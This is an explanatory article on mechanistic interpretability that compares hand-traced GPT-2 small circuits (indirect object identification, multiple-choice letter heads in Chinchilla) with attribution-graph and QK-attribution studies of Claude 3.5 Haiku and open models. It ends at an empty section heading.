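# Which GPT-2-era circuit motifs reappeared in attribution-graph studies of production models

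## What hand-traced circuits and attribution graphs can each see

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, the computation a language model uses to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers usually study circuits. A circuit is the subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that carries out one behaviour. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers traced a number of circuits by hand, many of them in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. They named the components that kept recurring, including name movers, induction heads, suppression heads and backup heads. A motif is a pattern of computation that recurs in this way across tasks or models.

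In March 2025, Anthropic used a newer technique, the attribution graph, to trace Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model at the time. Other groups soon applied the technique to open models. The Haiku study differs from the earlier hand tracing of GPT-2 small in both model and method. Claude 3.5 Haiku is larger and was trained differently, and attribution graphs show different parts of a model than hand tracing does. A motif found in GPT-2 small may therefore be missing from the newer work because the larger model doesn't use it or because attribution graphs can't show it.

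### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small and Claude 3.5 Haiku are both transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it back to them, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

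Two kinds of layer write to the residual stream. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers contain the network's neurons and work within one token position. Attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of several attention heads running in parallel. GPT-2 small has twelve attention layers of twelve heads each, so a person can examine all 144 heads one at a time.

An attention head's computation has two parts, a division that *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) credits to Elhage and colleagues' earlier work on small models. The QK circuit determines where the head attends. It computes a query vector from the residual stream at the current position, and a key vector for that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key gives an attention score, and softmax turns the scores into an attention pattern, a set of weights that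 add up to one. The OV circuit determines what the head copies. It weights the content of each position by the attention pattern and writes the total into the residual stream at the current position. The OV circuit is linear once the attention pattern is fixed, but the QK circuit is not, because it multiplies one position's content by another's and then applies softmax.

One of Anthropic's test prompts for Claude 3.5 Haiku opens with the sentence "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally." Its second sentence breaks off after "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". An attention head that helps produce this completion has a QK circuit that puts most of the second "Aunt" token's attention on the earlier "Sally", and an OV circuit that uses the information at that position to raise the logit for "Sally".

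### Tracing a circuit by hand

Hand tracing starts with a task narrow enough to have one right next token. The best-known case in GPT-2 small is naming the indirect object of a sentence. The researcher writes many prompts of the same form and pairs each with one that differs only in the respect under study. For the sentence above, the paired prompt might put "Mary" where "Sally" first appears. The usual metric is a difference of logits, here the logit for "Sally" minus the logit for "Mary".

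The researcher then intervenes on the model. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on both prompts, saves one head's output from the "Mary" run, and pastes it into the "Sally" run. If the logit difference shrinks or changes sign, that head was carrying the name. Path patching changes only what one head passes to one other head, for instance only the part that enters the second head's query. This can show that one head's output controls where another head attends. In ablation, the researcher removes a component by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts, then measures what the model loses. If a small set of heads still does the task after the researcher ablates everything else, that set is the circuit.

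Hand tracing has a large advantage for this question because its units are attention heads. Researchers can inspect each head's attention pattern and separately perturb its queries, its keys and the content it copies. The GPT-2 papers could therefore describe a circuit as heads passing information to one another, and state where each head attends and what it moves.

Hand tracing also has drawbacks. Ameisen and colleagues describe early circuit discovery as largely manual work that needed a specific hypothesis and custom-made validation each time. They object that whole heads and MLP layers are coarse units, since a single component does many unrelated things across ordinary text, and that patching does not generally produce linear weights between units. They also cite Miller and colleagues, who found that common scores for how faithfully a circuit reproduces a behaviour shift a good deal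 with seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method.

### Building an attribution graph

Attribution graphs use a smaller unit, the feature. Single neurons make poor units because most of them respond to several unrelated things, probably since models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore train an auxiliary network to re-express the model's activity as features. Each feature is a direction, and only a few of the very large number of features are active on any token. People can often tell what a feature means from the texts that activate it. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. In Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. Training minimises the squared error of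 these predictions plus a penalty on the number and strength of active features.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The research model's largest CLT had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Haiku's largest had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and an error of 21.7%. A harder test replaces all the MLP layers with the CLT at once and compares the outputs of this "replacement model" with the original's. For the research model, the two agreed on the most likely next token in 50% of test cases, which excluded tokens the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence. The 50% figure applies only to the research model, whose CLT has about half the reconstruction error of Haiku's.

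Lower reconstruction error does not always produce a better replacement model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that transcoders fell between two kinds of sparsified neuron on reconstruction error, but the replacement models built with them made predictions substantially further from the original model's than any neuron variant did. This result is a reason not to treat transcoder features as the model's own natural parts, however readable they look.

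A replacement model that agrees with the original half the time is a poor stand-in, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct. They also fix the attention patterns, and the denominators that rescale the residual stream before each layer, at the values the original model produced on that prompt. The local model matches the original's output exactly by construction, so the match is no evidence that the two work by the same mechanism. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

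The reason for all this freezing is that it makes the interactions between features linear. The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest output logits. The edge from a source feature to a target feature has the weight

A(source → target) = a × w

where a is the source's activation and w adds up every linear path from the source's output vectors to the target's input vector, whether the path runs straight along the residual stream or passes through the OV circuits of attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its activation before the threshold, apart from any constant bias. If three edges into a "say Sally" feature carry 4, 1 and −2, the feature receives 3. One backward pass through the model gives all the edges into a target, so the computation is cheap: Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, report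 times from seconds for a model of 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one of 14 billion.

Even on a short prompt there can be millions of edges, and pruning cuts them down. The algorithm takes absolute values, rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to one, and then adds up the strength of all paths of every length. If A is now the matrix of rescaled edges, the total influence is

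B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the logits, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one node in ten and about one edge in five hundred.

Error nodes also remain after pruning, and they show how much of the computation the graph leaves unexplained. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there. The usual summary is the replacement score, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines as the fraction of path influence from the input tokens to the output that avoids error nodes. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got 0.61 with a CLT of 10 million features and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders, trained one layer at a time, of the same total size. Improvements since then can be modest. *Cross-Layer TopK* raised the score by 0.04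 over 100 prompts by fixing the total number of active features across all layers, where the older rule gave each layer its own quota.

The features that remain still need a human reader, who groups similar ones by hand into "supernodes". This grouping is justified because features are often narrower than the concept of interest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. But grouping also requires judgement, which no automatic method they tried could replace.

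Finally, the researcher tests the graph by intervening on the original model, usually by setting a supernode's activations to a negative multiple of their original value and checking whether downstream features and the output change as the edges predict. Part of this test is nearly circular. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost certain to match the prediction, because the graph and the experiment use the same vectors. The experiment mainly tests the indirect effects, especially the change in the output. In the research model, across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. The same perturbation has fairly similar effects in the local replacement model and the original model one layer later, but the discrepancies compound over the layers after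 that.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which presents the Haiku case studies, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the published cases existence proofs and an undoubtedly biased sample, and add that even these capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A motif that turns up in a Haiku graph and passes an intervention test is decent evidence that Haiku uses it on that prompt. Not finding a motif is weaker evidence that Haiku lacks it, because Haiku may have used it on prompts where the graphs gave no satisfying insight.

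Attribution graphs have two further limitations that affect the study of particular motifs. By default, a graph includes only active features, so a feature that matters because something has switched it off is missing unless the researcher already suspects it and adds it. Each graph also covers only one prompt, whereas a hand-traced circuit, though narrow, covers a family of prompts. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "execution traces" as opposed to general algorithms.

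### What frozen attention leaves out

In the graph that Ameisen and colleagues computed for the Aunt Sally prompt on Haiku, edges run directly from "Sally" features on the first "Sally" to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit. These edges are correct but nearly useless, because they show that the answer came from the earlier word but not why the model attended to that word instead of "visiting" or "sad". The method holds the attention pattern constant to make the edges linear, which keeps the OV half of every head and discards the QK half that would explain this.

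The GPT-2 studies had mostly described the QK half. An induction head is interesting because it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and copying that token is the easy part. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that older methods could explain this case and that theirs might count here as "a kind of regression". The same problem arose with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to features on the "B" option, but it could not show how the model had identified that option as correct, because that happened in the attention scores.

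The graphs also have no nodes for attention heads, an omission that is less often noted. Each edge sums over every head, and every chain of heads, that connects its two ends. A name mover therefore could not appear as such in a graph of March 2025, even if Haiku contains many. At best, its effect would appear as an edge from a name at one position to the same name at another. The intervention tests did not fill this gap, because Ameisen and colleagues kept attention patterns fixed in those too.

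Work on open models largely has the same problem. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, a free library that computes these graphs, and list the missing attention features as one of its limitations. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses that library and also freezes attention, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) still treats attention computations as constants in its graphs.

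### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

In July 2025 an Anthropic group put the missing half back. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that an attention score, before softmax, is a product of two things: the content of the residual stream at the query position and its content at the key position. If each of these is a sum of features, one can multiply out the sums and get a list of terms, one for each pairing of a query-side feature with a key-side feature. They call this QK attribution. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write the expansion out. With separate symbols for the two positions it reads

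score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ sᵢⱼ + bias terms, where sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the query position, and bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the key position. The vector qᵢ is feature i's direction multiplied by the head's query matrix, kⱼ is feature j's direction multiplied by its key matrix, and d is the number of entries in each vector. Since sᵢⱼ depends only on the model's weights and the feature directions, only the activations vary with the prompt. Liu and Deng leave out the rescaling of the residual stream before the head reads it, and also the part of the stream that the features fail to reconstruct. Kamath and colleagues include both, using a linear approximation for the rescaling and treating the unreconstructed part as an error term with its own pairings.

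Suppose one head scores the earlier "Sally" from the second "Aunt", with two active features on each side. All the numbers here are invented.

| Query-side feature at "Aunt" | Key-side feature at "Sally" | Weight sᵢⱼ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| current word is a title (activation 3) | name of an aunt or uncle (activation 4) | 0.5 | 3 × 4 × 0.5 = 6.0 |
| current word is a title (3) | first name (1) | 0.1 | 3 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.3 |
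| a name comes next (2) | name of an aunt or uncle (4) | −0.1 | 2 × 4 × −0.1 = −0.8 |
| a name comes next (2) | first name (1) | 0.6 | 2 × 1 × 0.6 = 1.2 |

The four terms add up to 6.7, and if the bias and error terms contribute another 0.3, the score is 7.0. Most of it comes from the match between a title on the query side and, on the key side, the name of somebody with such a title. If the only rival position, say "sad", scores 4.0, softmax gives "Sally" 95% of the attention. Without the aunt-or-uncle feature on the key side, the score drops to 1.8 and "Sally" gets about 10%. Kamath and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Haiku. They scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", only inside the QK calculation of the relevant heads, and the model stopped answering "Sally" and offered generic aunt names.

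The same example shows a limit of the method. If the rival's score rises from 4.0 to 7.0, the attention on "Sally" falls to 50%, although every entry in the table is unchanged. Softmax makes the attention on each position depend on the scores at all the others, and explaining one position's score does not show which other positions scored high. Kamath and colleagues can also compute the attributions at the other positions, but they have no automatic way to pick out the ones that mattered.

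To know which head's score to split, they also had to work out how much each head contributed to an edge, since each edge sums over heads. The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them, so for this purpose they replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders, similar auxiliary networks that reconstruct their own input. They trained these on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. A single head's contribution to an edge, its "head loading", is then the product of the source feature's activation, the target feature's activation, the match between the two features through the head's OV circuit, and the head's attention from one position to the other. However, edges that pass through an MLP layer are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

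Liu and Deng have some evidence from two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, that the expansion into feature pairs reflects causal effects. They used the weights alone to flag features that should affect where a head in the next layer attends. They then removed these features one by one on real text and compared each with a control feature of matching size, active at the same token. In at least 93% of comparisons at every layer tested, removing the flagged feature changed the head's attention more. However, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), which finds features by a different method, reports attention scores that its recovered features only partly explain.

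### What counts as the same motif

Because the two methods miss different things, "the motif reappeared" can mean three things of increasing strength. Two circuits match in function when they do the same job, such as fetching a name from earlier in the text. They match in steps when they do that job through the same sequence of operations. In induction, one operation marks "Sally" as the word that came after "Aunt", another finds that mark from the second "Aunt", and a third copies the name. They match in parts when the same kind of component carries out those steps, such as an attention head with the same QK and OV roles. An ordinary attribution graph can support a match in function, and often a match in steps if the steps run through MLP features. Showing a match in parts, where the parts are heads, requires either head loadings and QK attributions or patching heads by hand.

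A finding from GPT-2 may be a small-model artifact, which holds in small models but fails in larger ones. It may also be a method artifact, which the tool itself produced and another tool applied to the same model would not reproduce. Because the GPT-2 and Haiku papers differ in both model and method, comparing them directly cannot separate the two. Studies that hold either the model or the method constant are more informative. Hanna and Ameisen used a single method on Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so a difference between those models is much more likely to come from their size. The company Goodfire held the model constant, using CLTs to retrace a GPT-2 circuit for comparing years that Hanna and colleagues had earlier worked out by hand. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues report somewhat different results from the retracing, which model size cannot explain. The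 CLT features responded only to narrow ranges of input, and the reviewers think this probably comes from the pressure towards sparsity in a transcoder's training.

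## Attention heads that copy the answer from earlier text

Some prompts already contain the word that should come next, and the model only has to pick it out and repeat it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the circuit GPT-2 small uses to do this for one kind of sentence. Researchers were still checking new methods against that circuit in 2026.

### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

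The task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The sentence names two people and then repeats one, the subject. A simple rule that gives the answer is to list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated sentences of this form from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time. The logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name a mean probability of 49%.

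"Interpretability in the Wild" used path patching to find the heads responsible, working backwards from the output. It replaced what one head sent directly to the logits with what the same head sent on a sentence from the same template with three unrelated names, and measured how much the logit difference changed. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. The paper then repeated the procedure on the inputs of those heads, and on the inputs of the heads it found next, until it had identified 26 heads in seven classes.

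| Class | Attends from → to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | word after the first "John" → first "John" | mark that word as coming after "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | second "John" → first "John" | signal that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Induction heads | second "John" → word after the first "John" | send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | last word → second "John" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
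| Name movers | last word → "Mary" | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | last word → names | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | varies, often like the name movers | copy the name if the name movers are missing |

Of the 26 heads, three are name movers, two are negative name movers, four are S-inhibition heads and eight are backup name movers. The other nine belong to the three classes that detect the repeated name.

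The name movers put 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average. To check that they copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix, and converted the result to logits. For all three name movers, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Since such a head would copy "John" as readily as "Mary", where it attends must explain why the model gets the answer right.

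The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) control which name the name movers attend to. They sit in the eighth and ninth of the model's twelve layers, attend from the last word to the second "John", and write into the queries of the name movers. When Wang and colleagues patched that connection for all four heads together, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John". The S-inhibition heads therefore make "Mary" more likely indirectly, by reducing the name movers' attention to "John".

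They do so with two kinds of information. The identity of the repeated name steers the name movers away from that name wherever it occurs, and the position of its first occurrence steers them away from that place whatever word is there. Wang and colleagues separated the two by building sentences that reversed one signal and left the other unchanged. Both mattered, and position mattered more.

The S-inhibition heads do not attend to the first "John" themselves. They get its position from the duplicate token heads and the induction heads. When Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of those heads from sentences with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. Patching from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position produced less than 8% of that drop. The early heads pass on a pointer,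 meaning the location of a piece of information, and only the name movers fetch the name.

### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. The first test, faithfulness, measures how closely the circuit alone matches the whole model's performance. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, and left the MLP layers unchanged. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 in the full model to 3.10, so the circuit retained 87% of the performance.

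This figure is less reassuring than it looks. A smaller circuit, without the negative and backup name movers and with fewer induction and duplicate token heads, came within 0.1 of the full model. A circuit can match the model closely and still leave out heads that the model uses. For completeness they therefore removed the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit C and the model M, and compared what was left:

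incompleteness = | F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

Here F is the average logit difference. The score stayed small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a greedy search that added heads to K one at a time to maximize the score found sets scoring up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Removing those heads makes the circuit and the model behave very differently, and the sets mix heads from several classes in ways that Wang and colleagues could not interpret.

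The third test, minimality, is whether every head in the circuit is needed. Removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value once a suitable set of other heads was gone. This rules out irrelevant heads, though some of the contributions are small.

If the model finds the answer by spotting a repeated name, as the circuit suggests, then repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary ("Mary had a good day") between the one that introduces the pair and the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small then preferred the subject, John, 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary passages. The added length was not the cause, because the error rate was only 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

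The account also explains little about the MLP layers. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first left performance on the task largely intact, but ablating all of these later layers together destroyed it. The first attribution graphs cover the MLP layers but treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't explain why heads attend where they do.

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) checked the circuit without intervening on the model. They take one ordinary run, hold its attention patterns and MLP activations fixed, and divide the credit for an output backwards among the components that produced it. At each attention head, they divide the credit separately for the query, the keys and the copied values. Starting from the three name movers on 100 IOI prompts, they ranked earlier heads by credit on the query side and on the key side. S-inhibition heads had a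 median rank of 1 on the query side and appeared every time, compared with a median rank of 10 and 48% of the time on the key side.

The results also support the earlier links. Duplicate token and induction heads ranked 1 and 2 among inputs to the S-inhibition heads' values, and previous token heads ranked 3 among inputs to the induction heads' keys. Chen and colleagues left first-layer heads out of these rankings, and including them worsens some ranks. First-layer components get high credit on almost any prompt, even when no name repeats, so credit alone can't show that a component is task-specific. Still, path patching and credit-splitting could easily have disagreed about which side of the name movers the S-inhibition heads act on, so their agreement is unlikely to be a method artifact.

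Evidence from larger models is thinner. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the output, but some of them attended to neither name. Chen and colleagues tested five models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In all five, the second mention of the repeated name contributed less to predicting that name than the first mention did, and at three sizes its contribution was negative. Some suppression of the repeated name therefore persists across a forty-fold increase in size. Chen and colleagues measured the contributions of input words, so their results don't show whether the larger models suppress the name with heads like those in GPT-2 small.

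### Lettered options in Chinchilla

Multiple-choice questions pose a similar problem, because once a model has worked out which option is right, it has to output that option's letter, which appears earlier in the prompt. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this step in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind research model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They used patching and attention patterns, as the IOI work had, so differences between the two circuits probably come from the model or the task.

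The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of roughly 16,000 exam-style questions, and each prompt ended with "Answer: (" so that the next token had to be a letter. Smaller Chinchilla models can't answer these questions. On a version with five worked examples, the 7-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 26% of the time, about chance, while the 70-billion-parameter model did so 68% of the time. Lieberum and colleagues also gave the models a synthetic test that only required picking the option that matched a given word, and only the largest model beat chance. They suspect that the smaller models fail because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data. Consistent with this, the later post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* reports that Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters scores over 90% on a nearly identical word-matching test.

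In Chinchilla, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) account for 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter. When Lieberum and colleagues patched in all 45 from a question with a different answer, most of the model's performance on that other question came with them. Four kinds of head stood out:

- Correct letter heads attend from the last token to the letter of the right option and copy it.
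- Uniform heads attend about equally to all the letters.
- Single letter heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, whatever the answer is.
- Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens and probably strengthen information already there.

The correct letter heads are the nearest thing to name movers. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to know what in their queries and keys picks out the right letter. They split each query q and key k into its average over many questions and the part that varies with the question, and multiplied out the attention score:

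q · k = q̄ · k̄ + q′ · k̄ + q̄ · k′ + q′ · k′

Bars mark averages and dashes mark the varying parts. Only the last term carried significant information about which letter was right, so the query changes with the question and specifies which letter to fetch. A fixed query meaning "are you the correct answer?" would have shown up in the third term, and it was absent.

Lieberum and colleagues also compressed these queries and keys to three dimensions without loss. Three is expected, since four clusters of keys, one per letter, always fit into three dimensions once their common average is subtracted, but the result shows that the head doesn't need the other dimensions. They guessed that the three dimensions encode something like "Nth item in a list". When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss, and with the digits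 1 to 4 the heads seemed not to contribute at all. The signal therefore depends partly on position in the list and partly on the particular letters.

That signal comes from another set of heads, the content gatherers. These attend from the last token to the end of the right option's text, and path patching showed that they change where the correct letter heads attend. The main content gatherer has a small direct effect on the output and a large total effect, as expected of a head that works by changing where other heads attend. The arrangement is the same as in GPT-2 small, where the S-inhibition heads write into the queries of the name movers. Patching in both models supports this partial match, but the S-inhibition heads turn attention away from the wrong name, while the content gatherers direct it towards the right letter.

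Lieberum and colleagues describe their results as noisy and at times contradictory. A component's total effect correlated only loosely with its direct effect. On questions whose answer was B, almost all of the 45 components had a negative total effect. They could not explain this, though they suspect that backup heads distort the patching results. They also did not determine how the content gatherers find the right option.

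### Lettered options in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Haiku work bears on that open question. The prompt was a question about the end of the Second World War, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The first attribution graph showed only a path from the letter "B" to the output. Kamath and colleagues guessed that the model copies the letter "B" forward onto "1945", where a "correct answer" feature becomes active. In their guess, a query at the last token then matches that feature and brings the "B" information forward, which leads later heads to attend to the letter itself. They could not test this until they had QK attributions.

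Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) found that a fairly small set of attention heads, which it calls "answer selection heads", carried the connections it studied in multiple-choice questions. In the QK attributions, "correct answer" features on the key side raised the attention score even when paired with a constant term on the query side, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. The score rose further when "need-MCQ-answer" features at the query position indicated that a multiple-choice answer was due.

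To test this, Kamath and colleagues changed the strength of the "correct answer" features on the key side of the heads, over the tokens from the text of one option to the start of the next option's text. In one version they only turned the features down on option B. In the others they also injected them into A or C. They report that the experiments validated the mechanism. The injections are more informative because turning a feature down can make an answer less likely for many reasons, but if the feature decides which option the heads select, moving it to A should produce "A".

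The graph suggests that the "correct answer" features arise from features on "1945" that represent it as the year the war ended and from "end of World War 2" features on the question. However, error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens, so it is still unknown how Haiku compares the option with the question to decide whether "1945" is correct.

The published tests used a single question. In a later note, which Anthropic asks readers to treat as preliminary, its researchers used 129 two-option questions. Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement of harmful intent came before the question. In 93% of these cases, the "correct answer" features were still more active on the right option than on the wrong one, yet the answer selection heads often attended to the wrong one. Using QK attributions, the researchers traced this to a refusal feature on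 the query side, which lowered the attention score wherever the key side had features that mark harmful phrases. Suppressing that feature raised accuracy to 93%, as did suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads.

This is a closer parallel to S-inhibition than anything in the question about the war, because a signal in the query moves attention away from a candidate the head would otherwise select. The parallel does not extend to individual components, because the GPT-2 study identified four heads that write the signal, while the Haiku note does not trace the refusal feature to particular heads.

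The Haiku and Chinchilla studies probably describe different stages of one process, though they seem to disagree about what selects the answer. Haiku's heads select something marked as correct, while Chinchilla's select a particular letter or place in the list. Chinchilla's correct letter heads attend to the letters, which come before the text of their own options. A transformer can't pass information backwards, so nothing at the letter "B" could show that the text after it is right. Haiku's answer selection heads attend to the options' text and the line breaks after it, much as Chinchilla's content gatherers do. If the studies do describe one process, correct letter heads would perform the last step of Kamath and colleagues' guess, in which later heads attend to the letter itself.

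### Selecting an option first and its letter afterwards

Work on open models supports this reading. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a given fact off a model's activations. A probe at the line break after each option could predict whether the model would choose that option. They trained the probe on school science questions because the right option in simpler tasks often repeats a word from the question. It still separated right from wrong options almost perfectly on a different task about colours.

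They then shuffled the letters while keeping the options in the same order. At the line break after the last option, probes could still read the winning option's position in the middle layers, but they could no longer read its letter. Close to the point where the model answers, probes could read the letter in the late layers but not the position. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models choose an option first and match it to a letter afterwards. A probe only shows that information is present, so they also ran patching experiments, which supported the same division.

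Other groups have found heads that fit the later stage. Tulchinskii, Kushnareva and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, call them "select-and-copy" heads and score the answer options by how well the heads' queries and keys match. They did this because a model may encode the right answer but still fail to output its letter.

*Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that a feature on an option can mark it as correct only if the model has already read the question, which isn't the case when the prompt lists the options first. The same problem arises with a question such as "which of these hands would win at rock-paper-scissors?", since the first option can't be right or wrong until the model has seen the second. The paper tests three Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, each on a type of question that it answered with at least 90% accuracy in either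 order. The heads with the largest direct effect on the answer were almost identical in the two orders, and the top ones had the same ranking. If the models use one mechanism for both orders, it can't be the "correct answer" feature.

The argument limits what one can claim from the Haiku result, since Kamath and colleagues tested one prompt, with the question first. But the head comparison is weaker than it looks, because it covers only heads with a direct effect on the output. The heads that copy the answer letter would appear in both orders, however that letter was selected, and Chinchilla's main content gatherer had only a small direct effect. The author accepts that a circuit built on "correct answer" features might use the same output heads and be indistinguishable in this analysis. Lieberum and colleagues had speculated that the content gatherers' query is a compressed version of the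 question, matched against each option's text, which would work in either order. A model could use "correct answer" features when the question comes first and this matching when it comes last, and the same heads could copy the letter in both cases.

### Turning "small" into "large"

Copying heads can also change what they copy. Haiku completes the French prompt for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand", meaning "big". The prompt contains the word the answer depends on, but not the answer itself. The first attribution graph for this prompt had edges running from features for "small" to features for "large", but it did not show what reversed the meaning. The researchers had guessed that certain attention heads, which they called "opposite heads", did this.

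Head loadings showed that a limited set of heads carries the small-to-large edges. The QK attributions for those heads involved "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features in the queries, the prediction of "grand" became much weaker, and the model began to predict "petit" itself and near-synonyms such as "faible" (weak). Suppressing the "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

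With the heads suppressed, the model produced synonyms of "small", so it still had the meaning available but failed to reverse it. If the heads had been the only route by which "small" reached the last token, suppressing them would probably have produced unrelated words. The synonyms therefore suggest that other routes carry the word forward and that these heads add the reversal, although the published test doesn't separate these two roles.

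The OV circuit in GPT-2 small's name movers reproduces its input, while these Haiku heads turn one concept into a related one. In both cases, a signal at the last token determines whether the heads attend to the word, and the heads' own weights determine what happens to it. Fetching and transforming a word is a more general motif than copying it, and the GPT-2 name movers may be its simplest case. Kamath and colleagues label heads by their role on the prompt under study and don't expect that to be a head's only role, so a head that reverses "small" here may do something different elsewhere.

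### How late the copying happens

GPT-2 small's name movers are in the tenth and eleventh of its twelve layers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues observed that attention in Haiku's graphs often acts early instead. Several studies of other models place the relevant heads in between. Chinchilla's content gatherers are in layers 19 to 26 of 80, and its correct letter head with the largest direct effect is in layer 40. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) trace the prediction of the answer letter to attention in a few middle layers. The Haiku heads that Anthropic steered to restore accuracy were also in the middle layers.

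Model depth may explain much of this. The IOI circuit needs four attention steps in sequence: a previous token head, an induction head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover. In a twelve-layer model, this chain, with some MLP processing in between, will end near the top. In an 80-layer model, the same chain would take up a much smaller share of the layers and could finish halfway up, leaving the later layers for other work. On this explanation, the name movers act late because the model has few layers, but the order of the steps would be the same in a larger model.

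The method may contribute too. In a March 2025 graph, an edge from an early feature on one word to a feature thirty layers higher on another doesn't show which layer moved the information. "Early" in those graphs therefore depends partly on which layers the features are in. Counting head loadings over many prompts could settle this for Haiku.

In the two models that Wong and colleagues probed, the winning option was readable in the middle layers, but its letter became readable at the answer position only in the later ones. Larger models therefore do not necessarily finish all their copying early. They can select an option early and retrieve its letter late on the same prompt.

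### Whether the difference comes from the model or the task

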